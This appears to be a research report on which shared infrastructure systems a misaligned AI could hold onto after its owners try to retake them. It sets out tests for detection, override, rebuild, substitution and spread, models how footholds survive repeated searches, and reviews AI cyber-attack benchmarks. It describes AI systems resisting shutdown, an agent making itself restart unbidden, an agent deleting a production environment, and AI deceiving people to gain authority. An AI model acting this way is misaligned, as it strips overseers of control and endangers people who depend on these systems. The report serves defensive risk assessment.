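# Which infrastructure single points of failure would give a misaligned AI lasting leverage

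## What lasting leverage over infrastructure means

Modern societies share a small number of technical systems: electricity grids, payment networks, cloud computing, the channels that deliver software updates, and the directory that lets computers find one another on the internet. Because many people need these systems, whoever controls one has leverage, which is the ability to change what those people do. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI system acting against its makers' wishes could gain this leverage. The AI might cause an outage that engineers then repair. It might also keep control of the infrastructure even though the owners know about it and try to take it back, and it could then bargain with that control for as long as it lasted.

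### Misaligned AI and single points of failure

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers can create one by accident, because they train today's systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can go wrong. One is goal misspecification, where people give the system a goal that doesn't match what they meant. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot.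 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An AI with these failures might seek power as a means to its goal, even though none of them involves a wish for power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing, and very hard to reach once the AI is switched off, so a capable AI with a goal that people would reject has a reason to make itself difficult to switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists resisting shutdown among the behaviours that misalignment could produce. Among the abilities that would let an AI persist, it includes offensive ones that "deter or prevent attempts by other actors to regain control". A captured power grid could serve as a deterrent, since people hesitate to attack a grid that hospitals depend on. Captured cloud computing would help more directly, because the AI could start new machines and copy itself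 onto them.

This argument is about what an AI would have reason to do. A real AI might lack the ability, inclination or opportunity to do it, and the experts treat all three as necessary. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent could carry out alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it first.

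A single point of failure is a component whose loss or capture stops or redirects everything that depends on it. Engineers try to remove such points by adding spares, but spares only protect up to a limit. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note that the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg breached five. They argue that societies have been resilient because they have many institutions that fail for unrelated reasons, and that concentration removes this protection, much as reliance on one crop lets a single blight cause a famine.

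An intruder saves effort by capturing a single point of failure, because one capture reaches everyone downstream. The AI market is also concentrated. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through APIs in late 2025. A misaligned model from one of those three could already be working inside many firms before it captured anything.

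### Stopping, falsifying and directing

An intruder can stop a system, so that nobody gets the service. It can falsify the system's readings and records. Or it can direct the system, making working machinery do what the intruder wants.

If an intruder stops a parcel company's deliveries, the vans stay in the yard and customers complain within hours. Falsified records are harder to notice. Chin and colleagues imagine a driver whose bonus depends on scanning every package at the right address, and who scans them all but keeps the parcels. The company's records look perfect until customers complain. Now suppose an intruder can edit the address list and sends one parcel in a thousand to a house of its own choosing. The vans leave on time, and honest drivers scan every parcel at the listed address. A few customers complain, but parcel companies lose a few parcels anyway. Somebody would have to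 compare the list with the original orders to find the fault, and nobody has much reason to do that.

Everyone who depends on a system notices when it stops, but an intruder who directs it can go unnoticed because most of those people still get what they came for. Going unnoticed does not make the intruder's control lasting if the parcel company can end the scheme by correcting the list and changing a password once it finds out. A hidden intruder can steer parcels, money or electricity, but it cannot threaten anyone with control that nobody knows about. Once it makes the threat, the owners start trying to end that control.

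### The five candidate systems

- A cloud control plane is the part of a cloud service that creates, changes, grants access to and deletes customers' resources, such as rented computers and stored data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest ones, and banks, hospitals, government departments and a great many websites depend on them.
- A software update channel carries new versions of a program from its maker to the machines that run it, which check them against a signing key, a secret number used to prove that software, a login or a record comes from its claimed source. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple run their own channels, volunteers run many of those for free software, and almost every phone, office computer and server depends on several.
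- A power grid carries electricity from power stations to homes and businesses and keeps supply and demand in balance from second to second. Network companies and system operators run it, and practically everyone depends on it, including the operators of the other four systems.
- Payment and settlement systems pass payment instructions between banks and move the money between the banks' accounts so that the payment becomes final. Central banks run many of the systems for large payments, companies such as Visa and Mastercard run card networks, and wages, shopping and government borrowing depend on them.
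- Internet naming, or the domain name system, translates the names that people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. A non-profit body called ICANN coordinates the top of the system, registry companies and network operators run the rest, and nearly every website, app and email service depends on it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms as examples of critical environments, where deploying an unreliable AI would have the most serious consequences. Update channels and naming systems get less attention in discussions of AI risk, but they belong on the list because so many other systems accept what comes through them.

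### Lasting control and recoverable disruption

The assessment depends on distinguishing lasting control from recoverable disruption. Lasting control continues after the owners know of it and try to end it. Recoverable disruption is harm that ends when the owners repair, replace or do without the affected system.

Whether control is lasting depends on how well it survives attempts to remove it, not just on how long it has been held. An intruder who goes unnoticed in a payment system for three years, but loses all access on the afternoon of discovery, never had lasting control. An intruder who keeps access through ten days of determined attempts at removal has at least begun to show it. The size of the damage is no guide either, since a storm can black out a region for a week and cost billions without giving anyone control. The next section sets out five tests for applying this distinction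 to a particular system.

The nearest established term is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which still appears in the 2026 edition's summary and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that this older phrase leaves open whether a case counts if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost.

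Such a case counts under the 2026 wording. This matters for infrastructure because rebuilding is nearly always possible in principle, so the dispute will be over whether it is "extremely costly", a term the experts don't quantify.

Other definitions require much less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that this wording, read literally, could include a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing, though they doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases. Wiping the database gave the agent no continuing control over the company.

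All these definitions concern control of the AI, which is separate from control of the infrastructure. Chin and colleagues complain that writers often fail to distinguish the two. Operators might shut an AI down and find that the grid's equipment still follows the AI's settings, or they might recover the grid while copies of the AI keep running elsewhere. An assessor therefore has to check both kinds of control.

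### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues proposed degrees of loss of control, rather than a yes-or-no definition, along two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI from taking further harmful actions and to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun. They compared interrupting the harm to catching a row of dominoes in mid-fall. Persistence does not include the difficulty of repairing the damage, which an infrastructure owner would also face.

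They named three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

To see where published scenarios fall, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. They kept a scenario only if it held enough detail for them to put a price on the outcome. Twelve survived. For half of these they found an existing estimate of the economic damage from a similar event, and for the other half they made rough calculations of their own. They then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

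score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold rise in cost adds a little under 7 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is 62, or about $1.4 billion. That dollar figure comes from a 2011 United States government assessment of national risks and is adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the twelve scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

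Of the twelve scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. Two concerned the disruption of critical national infrastructure. One scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, written by Kalra and Boudreaux in 2025, is close to the subject of this report. An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People pull the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues class this as bounded because people eventually get the systems back. Yet for part of the scenario the AI keeps control while the owners know about it and are fighting it, which is lasting control even though it isn't permanent. The bounded category could also include a very expensive outage in which the AI controls nothing.

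The scoring method cannot distinguish these cases. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario necessarily lies on the diagonal of their chart. They reason that harm costs more when it takes longer to interrupt, and they have some evidence of this for blackouts. But this reasoning fails for an intruder who quietly directs a system and does little damage from day to day, because that control could be extremely persistent and still score low on both axes. Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence can differ, but defend using one estimate for both as close enough for the scenarios they plotted. It is not close enough for judging infrastructure, which requires distinguishing an expensive outage from lasting control.

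They also acknowledge that they usually assumed events took place in the United States and that the boundaries between degrees are rough guides. They suspect that extinction is prominent among the twelve partly because it is so easy to quantify, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. The empty deviation category needs the same caution. People who write about the dangers of future AI tend to describe disasters, so the absence of small cases reflects what they chose to imagine and doesn't indicate how often small failures would happen. The three degrees are still useful vocabulary, and separating severity from persistence is sound, but the scores provide little evidence about whether a captured system would stay captured.

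### Failures that people recover from

Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard people lose control all the time, such as when they miss a train or a government loses an election. An AI can also make people lose control without gaining any itself. Chin and colleagues cite an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, after an AI coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rewrote the environment behind a service named Cost Explorer. The outage lasted over 13 hours, but it gave the agent no leverage, and the disruption ended once the service was restored.

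They argue that because nobody can prevent every failure, what matters is whether people can recover. They borrow this idea from the mathematics of stability, which studies how a system behaves after a disturbance. For example, a ball in a bowl rolls back after a push, while a ball on a hilltop keeps going.

The answer also depends on whose control is at stake and at what level. A delivery company that loses one lorry can send another, but it cannot deliver the goods if an earthquake disables most of its fleet. Similarly, an electricity company that loses control of one substation might still supply the town by another route, which would leave the intruder with very little leverage.

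This is a better guide to infrastructure than a price tag, but most of the everyday examples behind it, such as driving on a wet road, involve no opponent. A misaligned AI might watch the repair work and act against it, and Chin and colleagues leave for later research the situations in which other parties react. A good record of recovering from storms, faulty software and human error is therefore only weak evidence that owners could recover from an intruder trying to stay. Cases in which a human intruder fought removal are more relevant, though an AI's abilities may differ from a human's.

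## How to test whether control of a system would last

Five tests, taken in order, help an assessor judge whether owners could remove an intruder who resists. Owners must first notice the intruder, and they will then usually try the quickest remedy, which is an override if they have one. A rebuild takes longer, and moving everybody to a substitute can take longer still. Spread comes last because it can change the answers to the other tests. Owners who retake the captured point may find that the intruder has a foothold (unauthorised access it can use again later) on a thousand other machines.

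The tests borrow from ordinary incident response, but they measure how long the work would take against an opponent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on doing this work well. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The 2012 edition had a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards.

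| Test | Question | What the assessor measures | Nearest NIST function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | How long before the owners notice? | Time from first access to discovery | Detect |
| Override | Is there an authority above the captured point? | Time needed to use it | Respond, under powers set in Govern |
| Rebuild | How long does a clean rebuild take? | Time until the service works again | Recover |
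| Substitution | Can users switch or do without? | Time until most users no longer need the system | Continuity plans that run beside Respond |
| Spread | Does the captured point allow spread? | Number of footholds that would outlive the first | Respond |

### How long before the owners notice?

Dwell time is the interval between an intruder's arrival and discovery. Some of the best public figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-investigation business, which spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who settled in network-edge equipment, which typically lacks standard monitoring.

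The 122-day figure for spies is probably a better starting point for a misaligned AI than the 14-day figure. Many of the intruders behind the 14-day figure were criminals after quick money, who revealed themselves when they demanded a ransom. An AI that wanted to direct a system quietly would behave more like a spy. Even 122 days may be too short, because the figure leaves out intrusions that nobody has found.

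The longest-lasting access Kutscher describes came through BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that let spies back into network equipment, where they could read passing data and passwords. Some of these intrusions went undiscovered for nearly 400 days, and discovery didn't always end them because the program routinely survived standard clean-ups and restarts. Organisations that kept activity records for only the usual 90 days could no longer tell how the intruder had got in.

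The most useful evidence about a particular system comes from a trial in which a hired team changes a record or a setting without warning the operators, and the assessor times how long the operators take to find the change. The team should try stopping the system, falsifying its data and directing its actions in turn, because the times may differ widely. An inventory of alarms is weaker evidence because alarms may miss an intrusion. In 48% of Mandiant's cases, the first sign of trouble came from outside the organisation.

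Owners may also notice an intruder without knowing where it is. Nelson and colleagues call judging the size of an incident one of the most challenging parts of incident response, and warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked. The notice clock should therefore run until the owners know enough to act, which may be well after the first alarm.

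### Is there an override?

An override is an authority above the captured point that its holders can use without going through that point. If a burglar takes the keys to a rented office, the landlord has an override, since changing the lock doesn't require those keys. An engineer who can walk into a substation and open a switch by hand also has one, provided the captured computer doesn't control that switch.

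To test whether control of a system would last, an assessor can check whether someone has written authority to disconnect it or shut it down, and has used that authority in a drill. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to set out in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and to consider letting internet and cloud providers act on their behalf. An assessor can read those policies and contracts, but the drill matters more, and it should treat everything the captured system controls as hostile. Many overrides don't work under that assumption. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 targeted identity services, which decide who may log in, and the software that manages whole fleets of virtual machines. Administrators would use those same tools to take a system back, and an intruder who has captured the login service also controls any emergency account that depends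 on it.

Assessors also make a mistake if they check that someone has authority over a system but not what that person would know. In *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical electricity company whose engineers consult an AI assistant. An attacker corrupts the documents the assistant reads, and it recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. A tired operator, short of time, accepts the recommendation. The operator had full authority and used it to do what the attacker wanted. A person who knows about a system only through that system can't be relied on to overrule it once it has been captured.

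The assessor should also record how long an override takes, including the time needed to approve it. If a committee needs two days to approve a shutdown, the override has a two-day delay.

### How long does a clean rebuild take?

A clean rebuild restores a system from copies and equipment that the owners know the intruder hasn't touched. Planners already have numbers that look like an answer. NIST's guide to contingency planning for federal computer systems defines three of them:

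- Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption to a piece of work that its owner is willing to accept.
- The recovery time objective is the longest that one component can stay unavailable before the effects on other components and on that work become unacceptable.
- The recovery point objective is the moment before the disruption to which the owners can restore their data, given their latest backup. It sets how much recent work they can afford to lose.

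In the guide's made-up example, an office can manage for 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 hours without preparing reports. The recovery time objectives for its computers range from 12 to 36 hours.

An objective of 12 hours means that the organisation needs the machine back within 12 hours. People often mistake this for a forecast, but NIST expects some owners to miss their objectives, since it tells them to write a plan for closing the gap. That gap may be large. Nelson and colleagues recall that organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two when the 2012 edition came out, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

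A recovery point objective, which sets how much recent data an owner can accept losing, can also mislead when an intrusion goes undetected. A company that backs up every night might expect to lose one day's data, and after a fire that would be right. But after an intrusion that went unnoticed for 122 days, every backup from the last four months may contain the intruder's foothold, and the newest copy that is certainly clean could be older still. A bank can't throw away four months of payments, so it would have to restore its programs from an old copy and its records from a recent one, then check the records for falsification. That work is slow, and no backup schedule measures how long it takes. This is why Nelson and colleagues tell owners to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them.

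An attacker may have destroyed the backups. Kutscher describes ransomware groups shifting towards "recovery denial", in which they destroy backups along with the systems that the backups were meant to restore. Nelson and colleagues add that if a highly sophisticated intruder used methods the owners haven't fully uncovered, the owners may need to replace the hardware of every compromised machine. The length of the rebuild would then depend on how quickly the slowest supplier delivers.

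Technical staff also tend to underestimate how long recovery takes. TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity* gives the example of an organisation that can tolerate three days of downtime. Restoring the systems takes one day and resuming work takes the other two, which IT planners often overlook. Users remain dependent on whoever can interrupt the recovery until the service itself is back.

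The best evidence of whether control would last is a timed rehearsal of restoring the system on spare equipment, using backups the intruder could not reach. Without a rehearsal, an assessor can estimate the recovery time from the age of the oldest protected backup, the stock of spare parts and the delivery times for the rest. Successfully restoring one server is only weak evidence that operators could restore ten thousand at once.

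### Can users substitute something else or do without?

An intruder may keep control of a system but lose its leverage if users can wait or get the same service elsewhere. Maximum tolerable downtime shows how long users can wait, provided the figure comes from them. The invoicing office in NIST's example can manage for three days without invoices, so it has little reason to give in to a threat to stop them for one day.

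Networks are hard to leave. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why exchange tends to gather around a few hubs. New members prefer to join where many others already are, each arrival makes the hub more useful to the rest, and a rival has to persuade many of them to move together. One of their examples is SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank that left alone would cut itself off from most of the others.

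States' lock-in to a network need not be permanent, because they stay only while the benefits exceed the costs. Some systems, such as oil markets, have many sellers and so offer no single point of control. But where a substitute has to be built, that can take years, which is too long for a hospital that needs the service this week. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure for international trade, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless, then a new technology.

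Past outages are good evidence because they show how many people switched to a substitute, how quickly, and what they went without. Assessors misread that evidence when they generalise from one customer. If one shop's card terminal fails, shoppers can use the cash machine on the corner, but that machine will soon be empty if every terminal in the country fails. The assessor needs to know how much demand the substitute can meet when everybody turns to it at once, and whether it relies on the captured system.

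### Does the captured point allow spread?

Spread means creating further footholds that survive the loss of the first one. A tester can check for it by mapping which machines take software from the captured point, which accounts that point can create, and which of those footholds would still work after the owners had retaken it. An update channel is the obvious danger, as the SolarWinds case in the section on update channels illustrates.

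A system can reach many people without giving an intruder a way to spread to their computers. A payment system reaches nearly everyone, for example, but a payment doesn't leave anything on the recipient's computer that an intruder could use later. Thapa and colleagues discuss cross-system propagation, which includes one company's bad data misleading the next company's automated tools. The damage reaches the second company, but the intruder may still hold only one machine. Counting connections can also mislead, because a thousand open sessions under one stolen account are a single foothold if closing the account ends them all.

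Some evidence suggests that AI agents would look for ways to stay on a system without being told to. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms (2026)* describes an experiment on an isolated network in which an agent had to copy itself from machine to machine. In two runs, the agent also arranged for its copy to restart if somebody stopped it. The researchers hadn't asked for this or rewarded it, and their best explanation is that the agent inferred it from the general aim of keeping a copy running. The researchers removed these arrangements when they appeared. Two runs can't show how often this happens, and the experiment didn't test long-term survival.

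*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's foothold in a system survives after the agent's access is withdrawn or the machine's normal running is disrupted. The agent is given a limited foothold at the start, so that skill at breaking in doesn't affect the result, and is scored over six stages. Earlier benchmarks focused on breaking in, or included what happens afterwards without specifically measuring whether the foothold survives. A high score on an ordinary hacking benchmark is therefore not a measure of how well an agent can keep its foothold.

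### A simple model of how long the hold would last

The following model is this report's own illustration. It is meant to show how the answers combine, and its inputs are assumptions.

Without spread, the length of the hold is:

hold = time to notice + the shortest of (override time, rebuild time, substitution time)

Only the shortest of the three remedy times matters, because any one of the remedies ends the leverage. If there is no override, its time is infinite and can be ignored.

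An assessor should report separately how long an intruder controls a system before the owners notice and how long that control lasts afterwards. Suppose an intruder secretly directs one system for 122 days before the owners notice and use an override that takes four hours. The owners of a second system notice within an hour but have no override, a rebuild takes 60 days, and users would need 200 days to move elsewhere. The intruder controls the second system for 60 days, about half as long as the first, but nearly all of that time passes while the owners are trying to end it, which makes the second system much more worrying. Thapa and colleagues include a similar quantity, the delay between detection and containment, among five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure.

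The formula assumes that the owners start on all three remedies as soon as they notice. They may lack the staff to do so, or they may choose to wait. Nelson and colleagues recognise that owners sometimes leave an attacker in place to gather evidence, but warn that the delay can be dangerous.

With spread, retaking the captured point no longer ends the hold. The owners need eviction, which means removing every foothold. Suppose the intruder has *k* footholds and the owners search the whole system *n* times, removing what they find. If each search finds any given foothold with probability *p*, and the searches are independent, one foothold escapes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the owners find all *k* is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one survives is:

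1 − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ

With p = 0.9 and n = 3, each foothold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. An intruder with 10 footholds has about a 1% chance of keeping at least one, compared with about 63% for an intruder with 1,000. A single surviving foothold may be enough to start again.

Under these assumptions, the owners can still regain control by continuing to search. Each extra search offsets a tenfold increase in footholds, so two more searches bring the figure for 1,000 footholds back to about 1%. But this result depends almost entirely on the searches being independent, which they aren't in practice.

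### Why repeated searches miss the same things

Owners usually search three times with the same tools, so every search misses whatever those tools can't detect. BRICKSTORM lasted partly because it sat in equipment that can't run ordinary security software. AI defenders would help but wouldn't remove the problem. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that investigate compromised machines, found that the agents did substantially better on average than a conventional scanner, with the largest gap in finding the mechanisms that keep an intruder in place. But the agents still struggled to find those mechanisms, though they reliably identified other traces of the intrusion. Three searches by copies of one model might find little more than a single search would.

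If the model includes a 5% chance that the intruder hides in a way that none of the owners' tools can detect, the chance that at least one of 10 footholds survives three searches rises from about 1% to about 6%. Further searches with those tools cannot bring it below 5%.

The intruder may also replace the footholds it loses. If a search removes 90% of them and each survivor creates nine more before the next search, the intruder will be back to its original number by then. The 90% figure is a guess. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which reviewed AI agents that move between short-lived machines, found that nobody had established which detection methods would catch a meaningful share of them, or with how many false alarms. Any one machine may hold only part of the evidence. The review relied mostly on preliminary incident records and design proposals, so it supports neither a low nor a high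 value of *p*.

A wholesale rebuild removes even the footholds that nobody has found. If the owners replace every machine that the captured point could reach, 1,000 footholds are no harder to remove than 10. Success then depends on whether the copies used to rebuild were clean and whether the rebuild left anything out. A 2% chance of a contaminated master copy means at least a 2% chance that the intruder returns, however few footholds it had. Owners who rebuild in stages also have to isolate the finished machines from the unfinished ones, or the intruder can move back.

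If a misaligned AI's control has spread through a system, the owner has to fix every affected part, which takes longer than fixing a single point. Some infrastructure can't stop for that long.

### Leverage that rests on legal authority

States have openly kept leverage over shared systems for years. Farrell and Newman call this "weaponized interdependence" and distinguish two powers a state can gain from a hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to watch what passes through it, and the chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off.

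Their account of SWIFT shows both. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering sought access to SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records and SWIFT gave way. It was badly placed to resist because it kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia. The press exposed the programme in 2006 and some Europeans objected on civil liberties grounds, but the European Commission was still defending it in 2017.

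In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, including the central bank, to comply with a European Union law passed partly under American pressure. In July 2015, Iran's foreign minister was still making the removal of the ban a top priority in talks on its nuclear programme, and lifting it became a key part of the resulting deal. After the United States left that deal in 2018 and threatened sanctions, SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions again, although the EU opposed using SWIFT this way.

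This was lasting control by the definition used here, because SWIFT knew about it and had tried to avoid it, and the banks that lost access couldn't end it. The override test explains why the control lasted, since the American and European governments had authority over SWIFT and it had no higher authority to appeal to. Those same governments and their courts would oppose an intruder in SWIFT's computers.

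Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub in these ways only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions at home. The EU had SWIFT's headquarters on its territory, but its decision-making was so fragmented that it would have struggled to act without American pressure. The United States could compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' data under the PRISM programme, but it had no comparable legal means of ordering them to cut other countries off, and it preferred to keep the internet open. An intruder has neither jurisdiction nor institutions, so it can copy records or block traffic only for as long as it can keep the owners out. The later discussion of cyber coercion theory covers whether threats could make up for that.

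A capable AI might still acquire legal authority by deceiving people. It could take a job under a false identity, win a contract to run a system, or persuade an official to issue an order. North Korean IT workers have already done the simplest of these, using false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, which gives them an employee's legitimate access. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time to discover these workers was 122 days, the same as in espionage cases.

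These workers differ from the states in Farrell and Newman's cases because their authority lasted only while the employer believed them. An employer that learns the truth can dismiss the worker and close the account the same day, so this kind of control may not survive discovery, however long it has gone on. Other kinds of authority, such as a contract or a public appointment, are harder to withdraw. They might stay valid through months of legal argument after the deception came out, and the AI's opponents would be unable to end its control during that time. An assessor should therefore ask who could revoke the authority, who could close the account, and how long each would take, then use the longer time in the override test.

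## What abilities to assume the AI has

An override that takes four hours may be fast enough against an intruder that needs two days to take over a network, and far too slow against one that needs sixteen minutes. The verdict on a target therefore depends on which intruder the assessor has in mind. Three levels of ability cover most of what people disagree about:

- Today's agents are the AI systems that existed at the start of December 2026, working without human help and with their safety restrictions switched off. An assessor can't count on a misaligned AI to respect those restrictions.
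- State-level agents match the skilled teams that governments employ to enter foreign networks and stay there unnoticed.
- Superhuman agents are well beyond the best human experts at breaking in, at hiding and at predicting what defenders will do. Nobody has shown that such a system exists.

Researchers can measure only today's agents, and most of what they have measured is breaking in. Lasting control depends more on staying in.

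### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has roughly 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain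 the rise from 3 to 6.

"The Last Ones" is an easy target. The model starts with access to the network, which has no defenders or defensive software, and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already entered.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, "Zero Energy", which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has strong login controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection software, and AISI planted no route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur's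 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by an unrelated fault. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so the results show that the models are reliable at this task but don't rule out occasional failures.

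The network was easier to attack than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, and the network had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Two other omissions matter more for lasting control. The protection software raised alerts, but no person or AI responded to them. Each run also had a single narrow goal, to obtain an administrator's credential in the research part of the network, so the models never had to maintain the access they gained.

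Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also said the results don't provide evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or human help could improve them.

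OpenAI places Astra at the "Critical" level of its own scale for cyber ability. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives two conditions for this level, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Neither condition covers whether the model can keep its access after breaking in.

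One outside test suggests that AI models are improving faster at attacking systems than at evading detection. Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Irregular also found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict the "Zero Energy" result, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the two organisations attacked different systems. The evasion result is weak evidence because it comes from one firm's tasks, but evasion is the ability that matters most for staying hidden.

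### Industrial equipment

Grids, waterworks and factories run on control equipment that differs from office computers, and for a while the models seemed worse at attacking it. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's industrial network, "Cooling Tower". It got stuck among the office computers, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial machinery. The newer version finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. Like "The Last Ones", this network had no defenders.

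The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on real equipment in a Virginia laboratory that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. The models met all eight objectives that the firm had set. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in one run a model went from the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found that one gateway led to fourteen control devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, and noted that it could command them while making "the operator screens lie". An operator would then still have full authority to intervene but would see no reason to do so.

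The models paused for human approval before anything physical happened, so the run times exclude any difficulty the physical stage might add. Defensive tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and one controller initially rejected a stop command, but the models often found another way. They mostly used weaknesses that a skilled engineer could also have used, and they saved specialists days of work.

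In the largest published study of industrial targets, Frenos gave 10 models information about industrial systems and asked them to assemble attack plans. Frenos sells security products, so it gains when operators worry. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. But Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported that three others that Frenos also considered frontier models managed only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

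Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or find out whether the low scorers lacked ability or refused to help. Some plans left out critical steps or relied on access the model didn't have. Frenos stressed that the study did not show models choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. The success rate against a working plant could therefore be much lower than the 90% rate at planning.

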